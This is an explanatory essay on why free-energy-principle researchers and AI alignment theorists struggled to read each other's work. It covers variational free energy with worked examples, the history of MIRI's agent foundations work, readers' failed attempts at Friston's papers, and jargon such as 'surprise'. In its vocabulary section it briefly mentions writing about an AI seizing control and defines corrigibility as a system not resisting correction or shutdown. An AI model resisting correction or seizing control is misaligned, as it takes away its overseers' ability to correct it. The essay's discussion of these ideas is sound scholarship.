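# Why free-energy-principle researchers and alignment theorists found each other hard to read: jargon, notation, venues and standards of argument

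## The two literatures and the ideas a reader needs

The free-energy principle (FEP) is a mathematical account of living and thinking systems. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, and a growing group of collaborators have developed it since the mid-2000s, mainly in neuroscience journals. Alignment theory is conceptual and mathematical work on how to make capable AI systems pursue intended goals. Much of it appeared on two connected web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Both groups write about agents, beliefs and goals and rely on probability theory, but members of each have reported being unable or unwilling to read the other's work.

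Their subjects overlap because both groups want a mathematical description of an agent. FEP researchers begin with something that already exists, such as a bacterium or a brain, and ask what must be true of its behaviour given that it persists. Alignment theorists mostly began with a machine nobody had yet built, and asked how it would reason and what it would aim at. Both have to decide where the agent stops and its environment starts, and what it takes for a physical thing to have a model of the world. The definition of an agent is still unsettled enough to cause practical trouble. Jonas Hallgren, commenting on *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), a post by Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel about an alignment conference and its journal, complained of having no taxonomy of definitions of "agent". Riedel replied that the journal would love to see a comparison of the definitions in the conventional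 literature with those on the Alignment Forum.

### The free-energy researchers

The principle has precursors. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) mentions the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who proposed that people perceive by working out the probable causes of their sensations. It also describes a much closer precursor in machine learning, the Helmholtz machine, a neural network that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues trained with a function resembling free energy.

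Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, divide the later history into two phases. In the first, which began with a 2006 paper by Friston and colleagues, the argument was informal. An organism stays alive only while it keeps to a narrow range of conditions. A fish, in an example from Buckley and colleagues, is normally in water and dies if it spends long out of it. Organisms must therefore avoid observations that would be improbable for their kind. They cannot calculate those probabilities directly, so Friston proposed that they minimize a computable substitute, variational free energy. In the second phase, from 2013, Friston and others restated the argument in the mathematics of stochastic thermodynamics, the physics of systems under random fluctuation. Millidge and colleagues treated Friston's long 2019 monograph as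 the state of the theory at the time.

*A Living Meta-Analysis Architecture for Active Inference* (2026) reports that the literature grew at a compound rate of 20.36% a year between 2005 and 2026, which doubles it in under four years. The field has an Active Inference Institute, which was entering its sixth year according to its *January 2026 Newsletter*, and an annual conference that began as a workshop attached to a machine-learning meeting. Pablo Lanillos's call for papers (2026) for the seventh conference, in Madrid, invited work from neuroscience, robotics, machine learning and philosophy, among other fields. Researchers now apply the free-energy principle well beyond the brain. Possati (2026), for example, uses it in *Design, Cups, and Blankets* to think about the design of cups.

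### Surprise and variational free energy

Elementary probability is enough to define the central quantity of this literature. Suppose a gardener wants to know in the morning whether it rained overnight, but can see only whether the grass is wet. Rain has a prior probability of 0.3. If it rained, the grass is wet with probability 0.9. If it did not rain, the grass is wet from dew with probability 0.2.

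These numbers make up a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution over hidden causes and the observations they produce. Multiplying them gives the probability of each combination: 0.27 for rain and wet grass, 0.14 for no rain and wet grass, 0.03 for rain and dry grass, and 0.56 for no rain and dry grass. The total probability of wet grass is 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41.

The surprise of an observation, often called surprisal, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. The term refers to this quantity, not to a feeling. For wet grass, the surprise is −ln 0.41, or about 0.892 nats, where a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. An observation that was certain to occur has a surprise of zero, and less probable observations have higher values.

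Having seen the wet grass, the gardener can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.659. This updated probability is the posterior. The calculation is easy here because there are only two possible causes to add up. With thirty yes-or-no causes there would be more than a billion combinations, and for many realistic models nobody can compute the total at all. Statisticians then turn to variational inference. They choose a manageable distribution as a stand-in for the posterior and adjust it until it fits as well as it can. Variational free energy is the score that they minimise. In notation close to that of *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026), it is:

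F = KL(q(s) || p(s|o)) − ln p(o)

Here s is the hidden state (rain or no rain) and o is the observation (wet grass). The distribution q(s) is the current belief about the hidden state, which may be inaccurate. The posterior p(s|o) is the belief that Bayes' rule would give, and p(o) is the probability of the observation under the generative model, so −ln p(o) is its surprise. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the average of ln(q(s) / p(s|o)) over the hidden states, weighted by q(s). It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

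Suppose the gardener settles on a belief of 0.5 in rain. The divergence from the posterior is 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.659) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.341), or about 0.053. Adding the surprise of 0.892 gives an F of about 0.945. Other beliefs give other values, which the table rounds separately:

| Belief that it rained | Divergence from the posterior | Variational free energy F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (the prior, unchanged) | 0.267 | 1.158 |
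| 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.945 |
| 0.659 (the posterior) | 0 | 0.892 |
| 0.9 | 0.158 | 1.050 |

Variational free energy, F, is an upper bound on surprise, and the two are equal only when the belief matches the posterior exactly, as *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) also notes. The surprise here is 0.892, so no belief brings F below that value.

The formula seems to require the very quantities that were too hard to compute, the posterior and p(o). A rearrangement removes both:

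F = the average, under q(s), of ln q(s) − ln p(s, o)

This version needs only the belief and the joint probabilities in the generative model. For the gardener it is 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.27) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.14), which again comes to about 0.945. It also explains the name "free energy". The average of −ln p(s, o) corresponds to energy in Helmholtz's thermodynamic formula, and the entropy of q, which measures its spread, is subtracted from it. In the example, the average is 1.638 and the entropy is 0.693. The resemblance is formal, and Buckley and colleagues warn that the quantity is distinct from thermodynamic free energy.

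Machine-learning researchers work with −F, which they call the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, because it is never larger than ln p(o), the log of the model evidence. For the gardener's belief of 0.5, the ELBO is −0.945, just below the log evidence of −0.892. Researchers train variational autoencoders, a common kind of neural network for generating data, by maximising the ELBO.

### What the principle and active inference add

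Everything so far is statistics. Someone can minimise F to handle a hard inference problem without implying anything about bacteria or brains. The FEP is the further claim that any physical system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings can be described as minimising variational free energy.

The modern version of the argument runs roughly as follows. Random forces push a system about, but it keeps returning to a characteristic set of states. One can therefore write down a long-run probability distribution over the states of the system and its surroundings, and use this distribution as a generative model. States that are rare under it have high surprise, and the system tends to drift from them towards common ones. If a suitable boundary also separates inside from outside, an observer can treat the inside state as encoding a belief q about the outside, and the drift as a descent on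 F. The system need not calculate anything for this description to apply.

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, put the guiding question as "if things exist, what must they do?" They compare the FEP to the principle of least action in mechanics, which is not enough on its own to work out how to throw a ball. They argue that a researcher can get a falsifiable theory of a particular creature only by committing to a specific generative model for it.

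The boundary in this argument is the Markov blanket, the set of variables that separates a system's inside from its outside. It is meant to define "system" and "environment" exactly, so that it is clear whose beliefs are in question and what they are about. The usual condition is that the internal and external states are statistically independent once the blanket states are known, although FEP papers define the separation in more than one way. For a bacterium, Millidge and colleagues place the cytoplasm and ribosomes inside, the surrounding medium outside, and the cell membrane, potentially with the flagella, in the blanket. They divide the blanket into sensory states, which the environment acts on directly, and active states, through which the inside affects the environment.

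Active inference is a model of how agents choose what to do. The gardener's example shows why it is needed. Changing the belief can lower F only to 0.892, the surprise of wet grass under the model. Lowering F further requires a different observation. If the gardener dried the lawn and looked again, the surprise under the same model would be −ln 0.59, or about 0.528. Buckley and colleagues give a more natural example, an organism whose model prescribes a certain local temperature. The organism acts until what it senses agrees with the model, so the expectation functions like a desire.

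In active inference, an agent plans by scoring each available policy (a course of action) on its expected free energy, which is computed over the future observations the policy would probably bring. It then picks a policy with a low score. This requires assumptions that the FEP alone does not supply. The modeller must give the agent a set of policies, a model of how its actions change the hidden states, and prior preferences, usually a probability distribution that gives high probability to the observations the agent seeks. As *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) explains, these preferences play the role of reward in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards.

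### The alignment theorists

Alignment theorists more often describe goals with a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes whose expected value an agent is modelled as maximising. Suppose the gardener's vegetables need water only if it did not rain. Watering them has a utility of 5 whatever the weather was, because it takes some effort. Leaving them alone has a utility of 10 if it rained and 0 if it did not. Before looking at the lawn, the gardener expects 0.3 × 10 = 3 from leaving them alone, and so should water them. After seeing wet grass, the gardener expects about 6.59 from leaving them alone, and so should do that. Seeing the grass changed the probability of rain but not the utilities, because this way of modelling an agent keeps its beliefs separate from what it wants.

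Agent foundations is the part of alignment theory that seeks mathematical definitions of agents, goals and reasoning. The term is closely associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. By its own account, MIRI spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities concerned with existential risk and better reasoning, then turned to agent foundations in 2013. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out the programme in MIRI's 2014 research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Since little was known about how advanced systems would work, MIRI aimed to develop basic concepts and theory that engineers might need later.

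Soares and Fallenstein listed four topics under highly reliable agent designs: realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. Realistic world-models are for agents that have to reason about an environment that contains them. Logical uncertainty concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that one has not had time to prove or refute, and Vingean reflection concerns how an agent could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. Separate parts of the agenda dealt with tolerating errors and specifying values. The work on world-models comes closest to what FEP researchers study, while logical uncertainty has no obvious counterpart among the FEP ideas above.

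LessWrong is a public forum covering a wide range of subjects. Its team also built the Alignment Forum, a members' forum for alignment research whose posts also appear on LessWrong. Oliver Habryka's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) announced the site's opening on 29 October 2018, after two months of open beta. The site replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from around 2015, according to the EA Forum's entry *AI Alignment Forum*. It covered topics from technical models of agency to AI strategy, a broader scope than its predecessor's name suggests. The Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* reported several hundred contributors and about two thousand posts by about August 2021. It recommended four introductory series to newcomers, beginning with *Embedded Agency*, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI, about agents that are part of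 the world they reason about.

MIRI has since left this line of work. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* announced that public communication and policy change had become its top priority, because it had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time. That August, Demski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the agent foundations team, whose members went on as independent researchers. Most alignment research had by then moved elsewhere. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel wrote in 2025 that vastly more of it took place at machine-learning conferences and inside industry labs, and that it leaned strongly towards questions that experiments can settle. Much of the conceptual and mathematical work, the part nearest to the FEP, was still appearing on the two forums.

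## Failed readings and how they differ from disagreements

A legibility barrier is a feature of a work's writing or publication that stops a capable reader from understanding or assessing the work, whatever its merits. An undefined symbol can be a legibility barrier, and so can a proof in a supplement that few readers open. A false premise is not one, because a reader who understands it will still object to it.

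Such a barrier can affect readers in three ways. Some cannot parse the text, so they cannot say what the author claims. Others misread it, and accept or attack a claim the author never made. Still others could probably work it out but decide that reading on is not worth the time. Reports of confusion will tend to miss the misreadings, because people who misread a paper usually believe they understood it.

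All of these can look like disagreement. One way to tell them apart is to have someone restate the work in the reader's own terms, accurately enough that its author would accept the restatement. If the reader's objection survives, it concerns the substance; otherwise, the work was just hard to read. A newcomer to the gardener example might protest that wet grass surprises nobody, then drop the objection on learning that "surprise" means only −ln 0.41. But rewording won't settle the objection of a newcomer who thinks that dew wets the lawn on far more than one rainless night in five, because that newcomer disputes a probability the example assumes.

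The test works only if the reader has an objection, and a reader who understood nothing may not have one. It also depends on the restatement being faithful. A generous interpreter can repair a bad argument while translating it, and the objection then disappears even though it was right about the original.

### A journal club at Columbia

One report of a failed reading comes from Columbia University's psychiatry department and is unrelated to alignment theory. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018), quotes it from the journal *Neuropsychoanalysis*. The passage is probably from Freed (2010), a four-page review in that journal of five papers, including Friston's 2010 overview of the free-energy principle for *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*.

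The writer led a journal club of 15 researchers who worked with PET and fMRI, two methods of brain imaging. The group spent an hour and a half trying to understand Friston's overview, and failed. Its members held well over $10 million in grants from the US National Institutes of Health, and included three statisticians, two physicists, a physical chemist and a nuclear physicist. The writer then discussed the paper with a Princeton physicist, a Stanford neurophysiologist and a neurobiologist from Cold Spring Harbor, who could not understand it either.

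This looks like a failure to parse. The passage contains no complaint that Friston was wrong, so the test can't be applied. The passage does make some explanations less likely. The group knew mathematics, although a statistician or a physicist may not have encountered variational inference. These readers were also not far from Friston's own field, since Alexander credits him with inventing large parts of modern brain imaging. The obstacle was therefore not unique to alignment theorists.

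The passage doesn't say where in the paper the group got stuck, though, so the difficulty could have been the vocabulary, the equations or the argument itself. It is also one person's account of the whole group's experience, and ninety minutes is not long for a difficult paper.

Another group outside alignment seems to have expected the same paper to be hard to read. The Arnold Pfeffer Center for Neuropsychoanalysis in New York announced an open discussion of it, led by a psychoanalyst who was also a behavioural neuroscientist. The center described the paper as "dense but stimulating" and planned to focus on its first few pages.

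### Alexander's post and the talk at MIRI

Alexander's own attempt appeared on LessWrong on 5 March 2018, as well as on his blog. He had read several introductions and an interview with Friston, and had talked to neuroscientists who claimed partial understanding. He concluded that people were using "free energy" in several ways, and listed four:

- a quantity in variational inference, which the brain supposedly minimises;
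- a looser way of saying that a system approximates Bayes' rule as well as it can;
- a claim that reducing uncertainty is the one basic human motive;
- a formal description of homeostasis, by which a body keeps its temperature and heart rate within survivable limits.

He could not join these up with any confidence. Near the end of the post on Slate Star Codex he wrote, "Somebody please help?"

Much of this confusion arose because the material was hard to read. A reader who separates the statistics from the FEP, and the FEP from active inference, can tell roughly where each of the four meanings belongs. The claim about motives is harder to place. If Alexander misread the interview, so did the neuroscientist who had assured him that his reading was correct.

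The post also contains a restatement that may have changed the theory. Alexander quotes Wo's Weblog, which began with a simple version of the theory's account of action: a person who wants pizza assigns a high probability to already eating it, and then moves to make this true. Wo called that nuts, because people who reach for pizza know they are not yet eating it. After a closer look at Friston's papers, Wo suggested a version that avoids this objection by using one probability distribution for the person's beliefs and another for their goals. But perception and action then no longer minimise the same quantity, and Wo found this version more plausible and much less revolutionary. If Friston would accept it, Wo had at first misunderstood the papers because they were hard to read, but if he would insist on a single quantity, Wo had replaced the theory with a less radical one.

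An apparent success in the LessWrong comments is also open to doubt. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, posted a short translation between utilities and probabilities, with some remarks on planning. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of agents, thanked him and wrote that she finally understood what active inference was about. We would expect this response if legibility had been the obstacle. However, Christiano had begun by saying that he knew nothing about the discussion, so Kosoy may have understood something simpler than Friston's theory.

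The report about MIRI comes from the same comments. Eli Sennesh, a doctoral student in a lab allied to Friston's branch of neuroscience, had presented free-energy material at MIRI the previous March, and wrote that everyone there was "exactly as confused as Scott is". MIRI was then the main home of agent foundations, so this report bears most directly on alignment theorists. It is also the least detailed, a one-sentence aside from the speaker rather than an account from the audience. Sennesh does not describe what the talk covered or what people asked. Scott Alexander was confused about several things, so the comparison does not show which of them confused people at MIRI.

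Listeners at a talk, unlike readers of a paper, can ask for a restatement on the spot. If the MIRI audience did so and stayed confused, Friston's prose was not the only obstacle, and the explanation may also have been at fault. Sennesh reported having struggled with the literature for two years by March 2018, so the talk came about halfway through that period.

### A reader with a bandit problem

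The most detailed account of giving up comes from jamii, another commenter on Alexander's post. The year before, jamii had attended a guest lecture by Friston and questioned him afterwards. The commenter then spent several days working through the papers with a concrete exercise in mind, the multi-armed bandit. In this standard problem, a gambler must divide a limited number of plays between trying out slot machines with unknown payout rates and using the one that has paid best so far. A theory of how agents choose actions ought to yield a strategy for it.

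According to jamii, very few of the papers had concrete examples, and those that did often skipped important parts of the mathematics and used inconsistent or ambiguous notation. The papers did not all implement the same model, and Friston did not seem to have released code for his game-playing examples. The commenter was leaning towards "the emperor has no clothes" and was unwilling to put in more effort.

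Scattered Thoughts' *notes on psycgd02 principles of cognition* (2017), a set of course notes that appears to be one of the documents jamii linked to, records the reading in more detail. The writer understood why an agent can evaluate free energy from information it already has, and how acting to confirm predictions could lower it, but did not follow the connections to thermodynamics "at all" or see how prior beliefs about one's own behaviour could encode the rules of a task.

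The notes also contain a misreading. The writer correctly gives free energy as energy minus entropy, but then labels the entropy "complexity of model". That would mean a more complex model has lower free energy, yet a few lines later the writer says that the term penalises complexity. In this literature, complexity is the divergence of the belief from the prior, and it enters the formula with a plus sign. For the gardener's belief of 0.5, the entropy is 0.693 and the complexity is about 0.087. Clarifying the terms would end any disagreement about this, so it is a clear legibility failure, though a minor one in informal notes.

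Elsewhere the writer objects to the argument itself. According to the notes, Friston showed in a simple model that an agent which climbs towards more valuable states will spend more time in them, so valuable states become unsurprising. The writer asked about the converse, whether an agent that minimises free energy will climb towards value, and thought the argument seemed to run backwards. To answer this objection, Friston would have to prove the converse or show that the notes had misrepresented him, because clearer wording would not supply the missing proof.

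By 2018 jamii was suspicious of the theory for three main reasons: nobody seemed to have produced an accessible worked example, nobody seemed to have used the theory to solve a new problem or even a trivial one, and there were no good comparisons with existing models. Sennesh replied to parts of this, agreeing that the papers implement different models and explaining that Friston wants the principle to resemble a physical law more than a computer program. Sennesh also described how goals written as priors relate to utility functions. jamii called the reply "much more informative than most of the papers". This is good evidence that the papers had been a barrier, since jamii learned more from a few paragraphs by a sympathetic reader than from several days with the originals. But an explanation of the theory could not answer the complaint that nobody seemed to have solved a problem with it,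 because that complaint was about what the theory had achieved.

The commenter also said they would return if there were a Python notebook, or something similar, with a working solution to a standard problem such as the bandit. Writing one would force the author to settle the notation and fill in the skipped steps, but the result would also show that the method can solve something. If jamii had come back after seeing such a notebook, it would still be unclear which of these had been missing.

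### Two readers of the depression paper

The test works best on the paper that had drawn Alexander to the subject in the first place, because one reader gave up on it, another read it through, and both recorded their objections. Clark, Watson and Friston (2018), in *What is mood?*, propose that emotions reflect how predictable the consequences of one's actions seem at the moment. Mood is a longer-lasting expectation about that predictability. In their own terms it is a "hyperprior", a prior belief about the settings of other prior beliefs. They describe mood disorders by how predictable a person expects the world to be and how firmly the person holds that expectation:

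| Condition | Expected predictability | Confidence in that expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | Low | High |
| Anxiety, or anxious depression | Low | Low |
| Mania | High | High |

Qiaochu Yuan, another commenter under Alexander's post, started the paper, found it "annoying to read" and stopped. Yuan complained that it used far more jargon than seemed necessary, but admitted not knowing what was standard in the field. Yuan also left two specific objections, so this was not just a case of someone deciding to stop reading.

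One objection was about statistics. Clark and colleagues treat expectation and precision (the inverse of variance) as the sufficient statistics of the brain's beliefs, meaning that these two numbers are enough to specify the whole distribution. Yuan pointed out that this is true of Gaussian distributions (bell curves) but not of distributions in general. Free-energy papers commonly assume that beliefs are Gaussian, but Clark and colleagues introduce the phrase without stating the assumption. Adding "if beliefs are Gaussian" removes the objection as Yuan put it, so the problem was legibility. Someone could still doubt that the brain's beliefs are Gaussian, but Yuan did not raise that.

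The other objection was that the account of depression sounded like anxiety. Clark and colleagues conjecture that depression occurs when the brain is "certain that it will encounter an uncertain environment". Yuan had experienced anxiety as tremendous uncertainty about whether something was happening when it felt like a matter of life and death, and depression as something closer to certainty that nothing good would ever happen. Restating the model answers part of the objection, because the model does separate the two conditions by how certain the person is, much as Yuan would. But the depressed person in the model is certain that things will be unpredictable, rather than bad as in Yuan's description. The model has no separate axis for how good or bad the expected outcome is.

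Alexander got stuck in the same place after reading the whole paper. Three days after his first post, he restated it for his readers in Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018), using the example of a greenish piece of paper on the ground. A happy person tends to think it is a dollar bill and bend down for it, while a depressed person assumes it is litter. Alexander could not see why the depressed person would be sure it isn't a dollar, when someone who expects the world to be unpredictable should have no idea. He also doubted that the theory could explain why lottery winners look happy, since a one-in-ten-million win ought to make the world seem very unpredictable.

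His restatement was not entirely accurate. He summarised their account of depression as a confident prediction of bad outcomes, whereas Clark and colleagues wrote of unpredictable outcomes, and he accused them of switching between the two. Restoring their word does not help them much, because his objection then applies to their premise that negative emotion is a loss of predictability, which they take from earlier theoretical work. This disagreement is about substance and seems fair to me.

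Alexander still had this objection when he wrote on a later blog, Astral Codex Ten. There he described low confidence and a confident expectation of bad things as two competing models of depression that did not really fit together, and he hoped that a paper by Van der Bergh and colleagues would reconcile them. By then he wanted a better theory of depression, and a clearer explanation of the old one would not have satisfied him.

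### Why giving up proves little

All of these reports are anecdotes from people who chose to tell them, so we can't use them to estimate how many alignment theorists tried to read the free-energy papers and failed. Alexander describes an internet fandom devoted to not understanding Friston, with its own parody Twitter account, so there was little embarrassment in admitting confusion. People who read the papers without difficulty had less reason to comment, and people who gave up after a page may never have mentioned it. The reports also cover only people struggling with free-energy papers, so we can't learn from them how free-energy researchers fared with the alignment literature.

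How long someone keeps reading depends on how difficult the text is and what they expect to gain from it. Suppose a theory takes thirty hours to understand and would be worth a hundred hours if it turned out to be sound. A reader who gives it a 50% chance of being sound can justify fifty hours and will finish, while one who gives it a 10% chance can justify only ten and will give up. The second reader's failure shows that the text takes more than ten hours to understand, as many well-written textbooks do.

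Alexander wrote that he would normally have given up at this point, but carried on because Friston was the most-cited living neuroscientist and had contributed to most of the interesting work of the previous decade. He would probably have stopped sooner if an unknown author had written the same prose.

When a theory is hard to read, readers may expect less of it and treat the difficulty as evidence against it. A commenter called Shannon listed the impenetrability of Friston's work alongside its apparent unfalsifiability and the lack of any remarkable result, and took the three together as strong evidence that the theory was probably pointless.

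Some people had little trouble reading the theory but still rejected it. Charlie Steiner thought a 2009 article by Friston was very clear about what it proposed and not at all tautological. But Steiner found no reason to believe the equations, either in that article or when skimming the 2010 overview. Sennesh's reply defended Friston's general approach but did not supply a derivation.

Low expectations do not explain every complaint about the writing, however. Sennesh thought there was a lot to the biological side of the theory, spent two years on the papers, and learned to use them. Sennesh still declined to explain "pure" active inference in the comments, saying it was too complicated and too badly written to give a useful intuition.

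## Ordinary words with technical meanings

Free-energy researchers often give technical senses to familiar words, such as "surprise", "prediction", "belief" and "inference". Alignment theorists more often coin terms, such as "mesa-optimizer" for a trained system that runs its own search for ways to achieve some objective, and "corrigibility" for an AI system's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down. Newcomers can tell that they don't know what "mesa-optimizer" means and look it up, but they can read for pages without realizing that they have misunderstood "surprise".

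This contrast is a real tendency, but both literatures contain plenty of exceptions. Where it holds, readers are likely to misread an FEP paper but to notice when they don't understand an alignment post.

### Borrowed words and coined words

*Cultivating creativity* explains that "beliefs" in this literature are probabilities that the brain's physiology encodes, and that they need not correspond to anything a person could put into words. "Expectation" can be even further from its ordinary meaning. Under Slate Star Codex's *Translating Predictive Coding Into Perceptual Control* (2019), another of Alexander's posts, a sceptical commenter asked for an FEP description of how bacteria find food. A bacterium alternates between swimming straight and tumbling at random, depending on how much of certain proteins is active inside it. A commenter called A. Korba answered that the bacterium has an "expectation"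 about that amount, meaning the threshold at which it switches. Someone who takes expectations to be mental states would find this claim absurd or astonishing.

But FEP papers also contain a lot of obviously technical jargon. In one short discussion with two colleagues, Friston uses "autopoietic", "econiche", "conspecific" and "ergodic". Qiaochu Yuan, who gave up on the depression paper, was complaining about this kind of jargon.

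The name "free energy" causes a different problem, because it already has a technical meaning in thermodynamics. Two people who commented on Schwarz's *The lure of free energy*, the Wo's Weblog post that Alexander had quoted, objected to the name for this reason. One had first thought of Gibbs free energy, and the other expected readers who knew thermodynamics to be the most confused.

"Surprise" has more than one technical sense, so a reader who realises the word is technical could still pick the wrong quantity. *Novelty or Surprise?* credits Tribus with the word "surprisal" for the quantity that FEP papers call surprise, and contrasts it with "Bayesian surprise", which measures how far an observation changes someone's beliefs. The usual illustration is a television showing static. Each frame is extremely improbable, so the surprisal stays high, but the viewer soon stops learning from it,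 so the Bayesian surprise falls. For the gardener who sees wet grass, the surprisal is 0.892 nats and the Bayesian surprise, the divergence of the posterior from the prior, is about 0.273 nats.

"Corrigible" ordinarily means capable of being corrected, so a newcomer can guess roughly what alignment theorists mean by "corrigibility". The guess would leave out the important requirement that the system must not try to prevent the correction.

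The larger exceptions are words like "reward", "goal" and "agent". Alex Turner's post *Dreams of AI alignment* warns alignment researchers about suggestive names. It quotes an old memo on artificial intelligence that criticised programmers for labelling parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", as though the label could supply the ability. In alignment, "reward" can mislead in a similar way. In reinforcement learning, it means a number that the training process uses to adjust a system, but in everyday speech it means something a person wants to get. Someone can therefore go from "we trained this system with rewards" to "this system wants rewards" without arguing for the step.

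Alignment researchers disagree about how often their colleagues do this. In the discussion of *Dreams of AI alignment*, one commenter thought that Ajeya Cotra, who had written about how an AI might seize control, relied heavily on the word "reward" when predicting what such a system would aim for. Another replied that Cotra had been reasonably careful, and pointed to a passage acknowledging that "maximize reward" is ambiguous. These were experienced readers arguing about their own field's vocabulary, so insiders can be misled too. A further commenter's list of problematic terms included "mesa optimization" alongside "optimizer" and "goal". Readers may look up a coined term and still be misled by a familiar word in its definition.

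### Why a surprise-minimiser leaves the dark room

The best-known puzzle about the free-energy principle depends partly on the word "surprise". If living things minimise surprise, why doesn't an animal find a dark, quiet room, where nothing unexpected happens, and stay there? *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012) discusses this puzzle as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Chris Thornton) and a philosopher (Andy Clark).

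In *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013), Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues call the puzzle "merely a misapprehension" about the word "surprise". In ordinary speech, a place full of surprises is one where things keep changing. Surprisal measures how improbable an observation is under the agent's model, so even a monotonous observation can have high surprisal. Friston gives the example of arriving for a football match and finding the ground empty. There is little to see and nothing changes, but the visitor is surprised.

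The two papers express this difference with two entropies, where entropy is the long-run average of surprise. H(s) depends only on how much the sensory signal s varies, so it is small in a dark room. H(s|m) also depends on m, the model the agent already has when it enters the room. Friston claims that organisms keep H(s|m) low.

A small calculation shows how a model can make the dark room surprising. Suppose the agent treats what it sees and how well fed it is as independent, so their probabilities multiply and their surprises add. In the dark room, it gives darkness a probability of 0.9. The kitchen has more to look at, so the agent gives the particular scene it sees there a probability of only 0.2. In either room, it gives being fed a probability of 0.9 and starving a probability of 0.01.

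If the agent stays in the room until it starves, its total surprise is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.01, or about 4.71 nats. If it goes to the kitchen and eats, the total is −ln 0.2 − ln 0.9, or about 1.71 nats. Seeing the kitchen is more surprising than seeing the room, but starving is so improbable under the model that leaving is a much better choice.

This removes the part of the puzzle that came from the word's everyday meaning. A reader who considers only how eventful the surroundings are will compare 0.11 nats for the darkness with 1.61 nats for the kitchen scene and conclude that the agent should stay in the dark.

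The agent leaves, however, only because of the figure of 0.01, and no competent forecaster would give that probability to starving in a room without food. Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), make this point about predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain works to minimise its prediction errors. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who observed that someone lying in the dark could predict the course of their hunger perfectly well: they would get hungrier and then die. If the model forecasts this and gives starvation in the room a probability of 0.99, staying costs hardly anything:

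| How the model treats food | Surprise of staying | Surprise of going to the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 0.11 | 1.61 |
| Expects to be fed wherever the agent is | 4.71 | 1.71 |
| Forecasts starvation in the room and a meal in the kitchen | 0.12 | 1.71 |

The agent therefore gets up only if it keeps expecting to be fed when all the evidence is against it. The technical definition of surprise does not explain where that expectation comes from.

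Friston's explanation is that animals inherit models that evolved to suit their way of life, and for most of them a dark room without food is improbable. Animals adapted to caves have models that make darkness unsurprising. Thornton was not satisfied. He imagined four camera robots in a football stadium, which all minimise surprise but assign probabilities in different ways. Each sees the same patch of pink. One crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the patch's outline, another does nothing, a third wanders off and settles in front of a tartan flag, and the fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. "Minimise surprise" fits all four, so we cannot predict from it alone which behaviour to expect.

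Friston replied that selection would favour whichever robot had the lowest average free energy. Clark pointed out that someone must first specify the robots' job and the period to average over, and could not see what in the theory determined either. Friston thought the theory determined both, and the conversation ended without full agreement.

Evolution is a reasonable answer, but we still can't infer an animal's goals from the states its species usually occupies. Schwarz points out that most of an insect's thousands of offspring die very young, yet insects do not try to die, and that animals go to great lengths to mate though mating is often rare. If the model recorded only how common each state was, early death would count as expected and mating as surprising, so an animal would seek early death and avoid mating.

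*Controlled Optimism*, a reply by Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark to Sun and Firestone, names several sources for these expectations. Some are innate, such as the expectation of adequate blood sugar, which persists even through a famine. Others come from habit, or from parents and peers. Each has a precision, which is the confidence with which the brain holds it. The brain acts to fulfil a high-precision expectation instead of giving it up. In a hunger striker, a political expectation temporarily has higher precision than the expectation of adequate blood sugar.

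Sun and Firestone object in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* that calling such predictions "optimistic" reintroduces desires, because an optimistic prediction is one that matches what somebody wants. An ascetic might optimistically predict a day of solitary meditation, while someone else might predict a feast. They also imagine a "Homeostatic Room" with an intravenous drip and a thermostat, and doubt that a person would stay there. In the calculation above, a drip that made being fed as likely as it is in the kitchen would cut the surprise of staying to 0.21 nats, and the agent would never leave.

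They understood the technical sense of surprise and still objected, so this disagreement is about the theory. Other disagreements are harder to classify. A review of the main textbook, *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who wrote that staying in a dark room would be the best way to reduce surprise. The reviewer answers that surprise always depends on a particular model. That corrects the everyday reading, but Godfrey-Smith could still ask how the model came to expect anything other than a dark room. *The Problems with Prediction* describes the dark room problem as a cluster of related concerns, which helps explain why some people declare it solved while others keep raising it.

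### What a thermostat predicts

"Prediction" can mislead more than "surprise", because its technical sense sometimes contradicts its everyday one. In an example from Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, someone who steps outside in Antarctica predicts, in the everyday sense, being uncomfortably cold. In the FEP sense, that person predicts being comfortable, and goes indoors to make the prediction come true. Alexander preferred the term "set point", from William Powers's perceptual control theory, which explains behaviour as keeping what one perceives close to a reference value. He thought the dark-room puzzle didn't arise on this account, because an agent with set points for food, activity and company has no reason to lie in a dark room.

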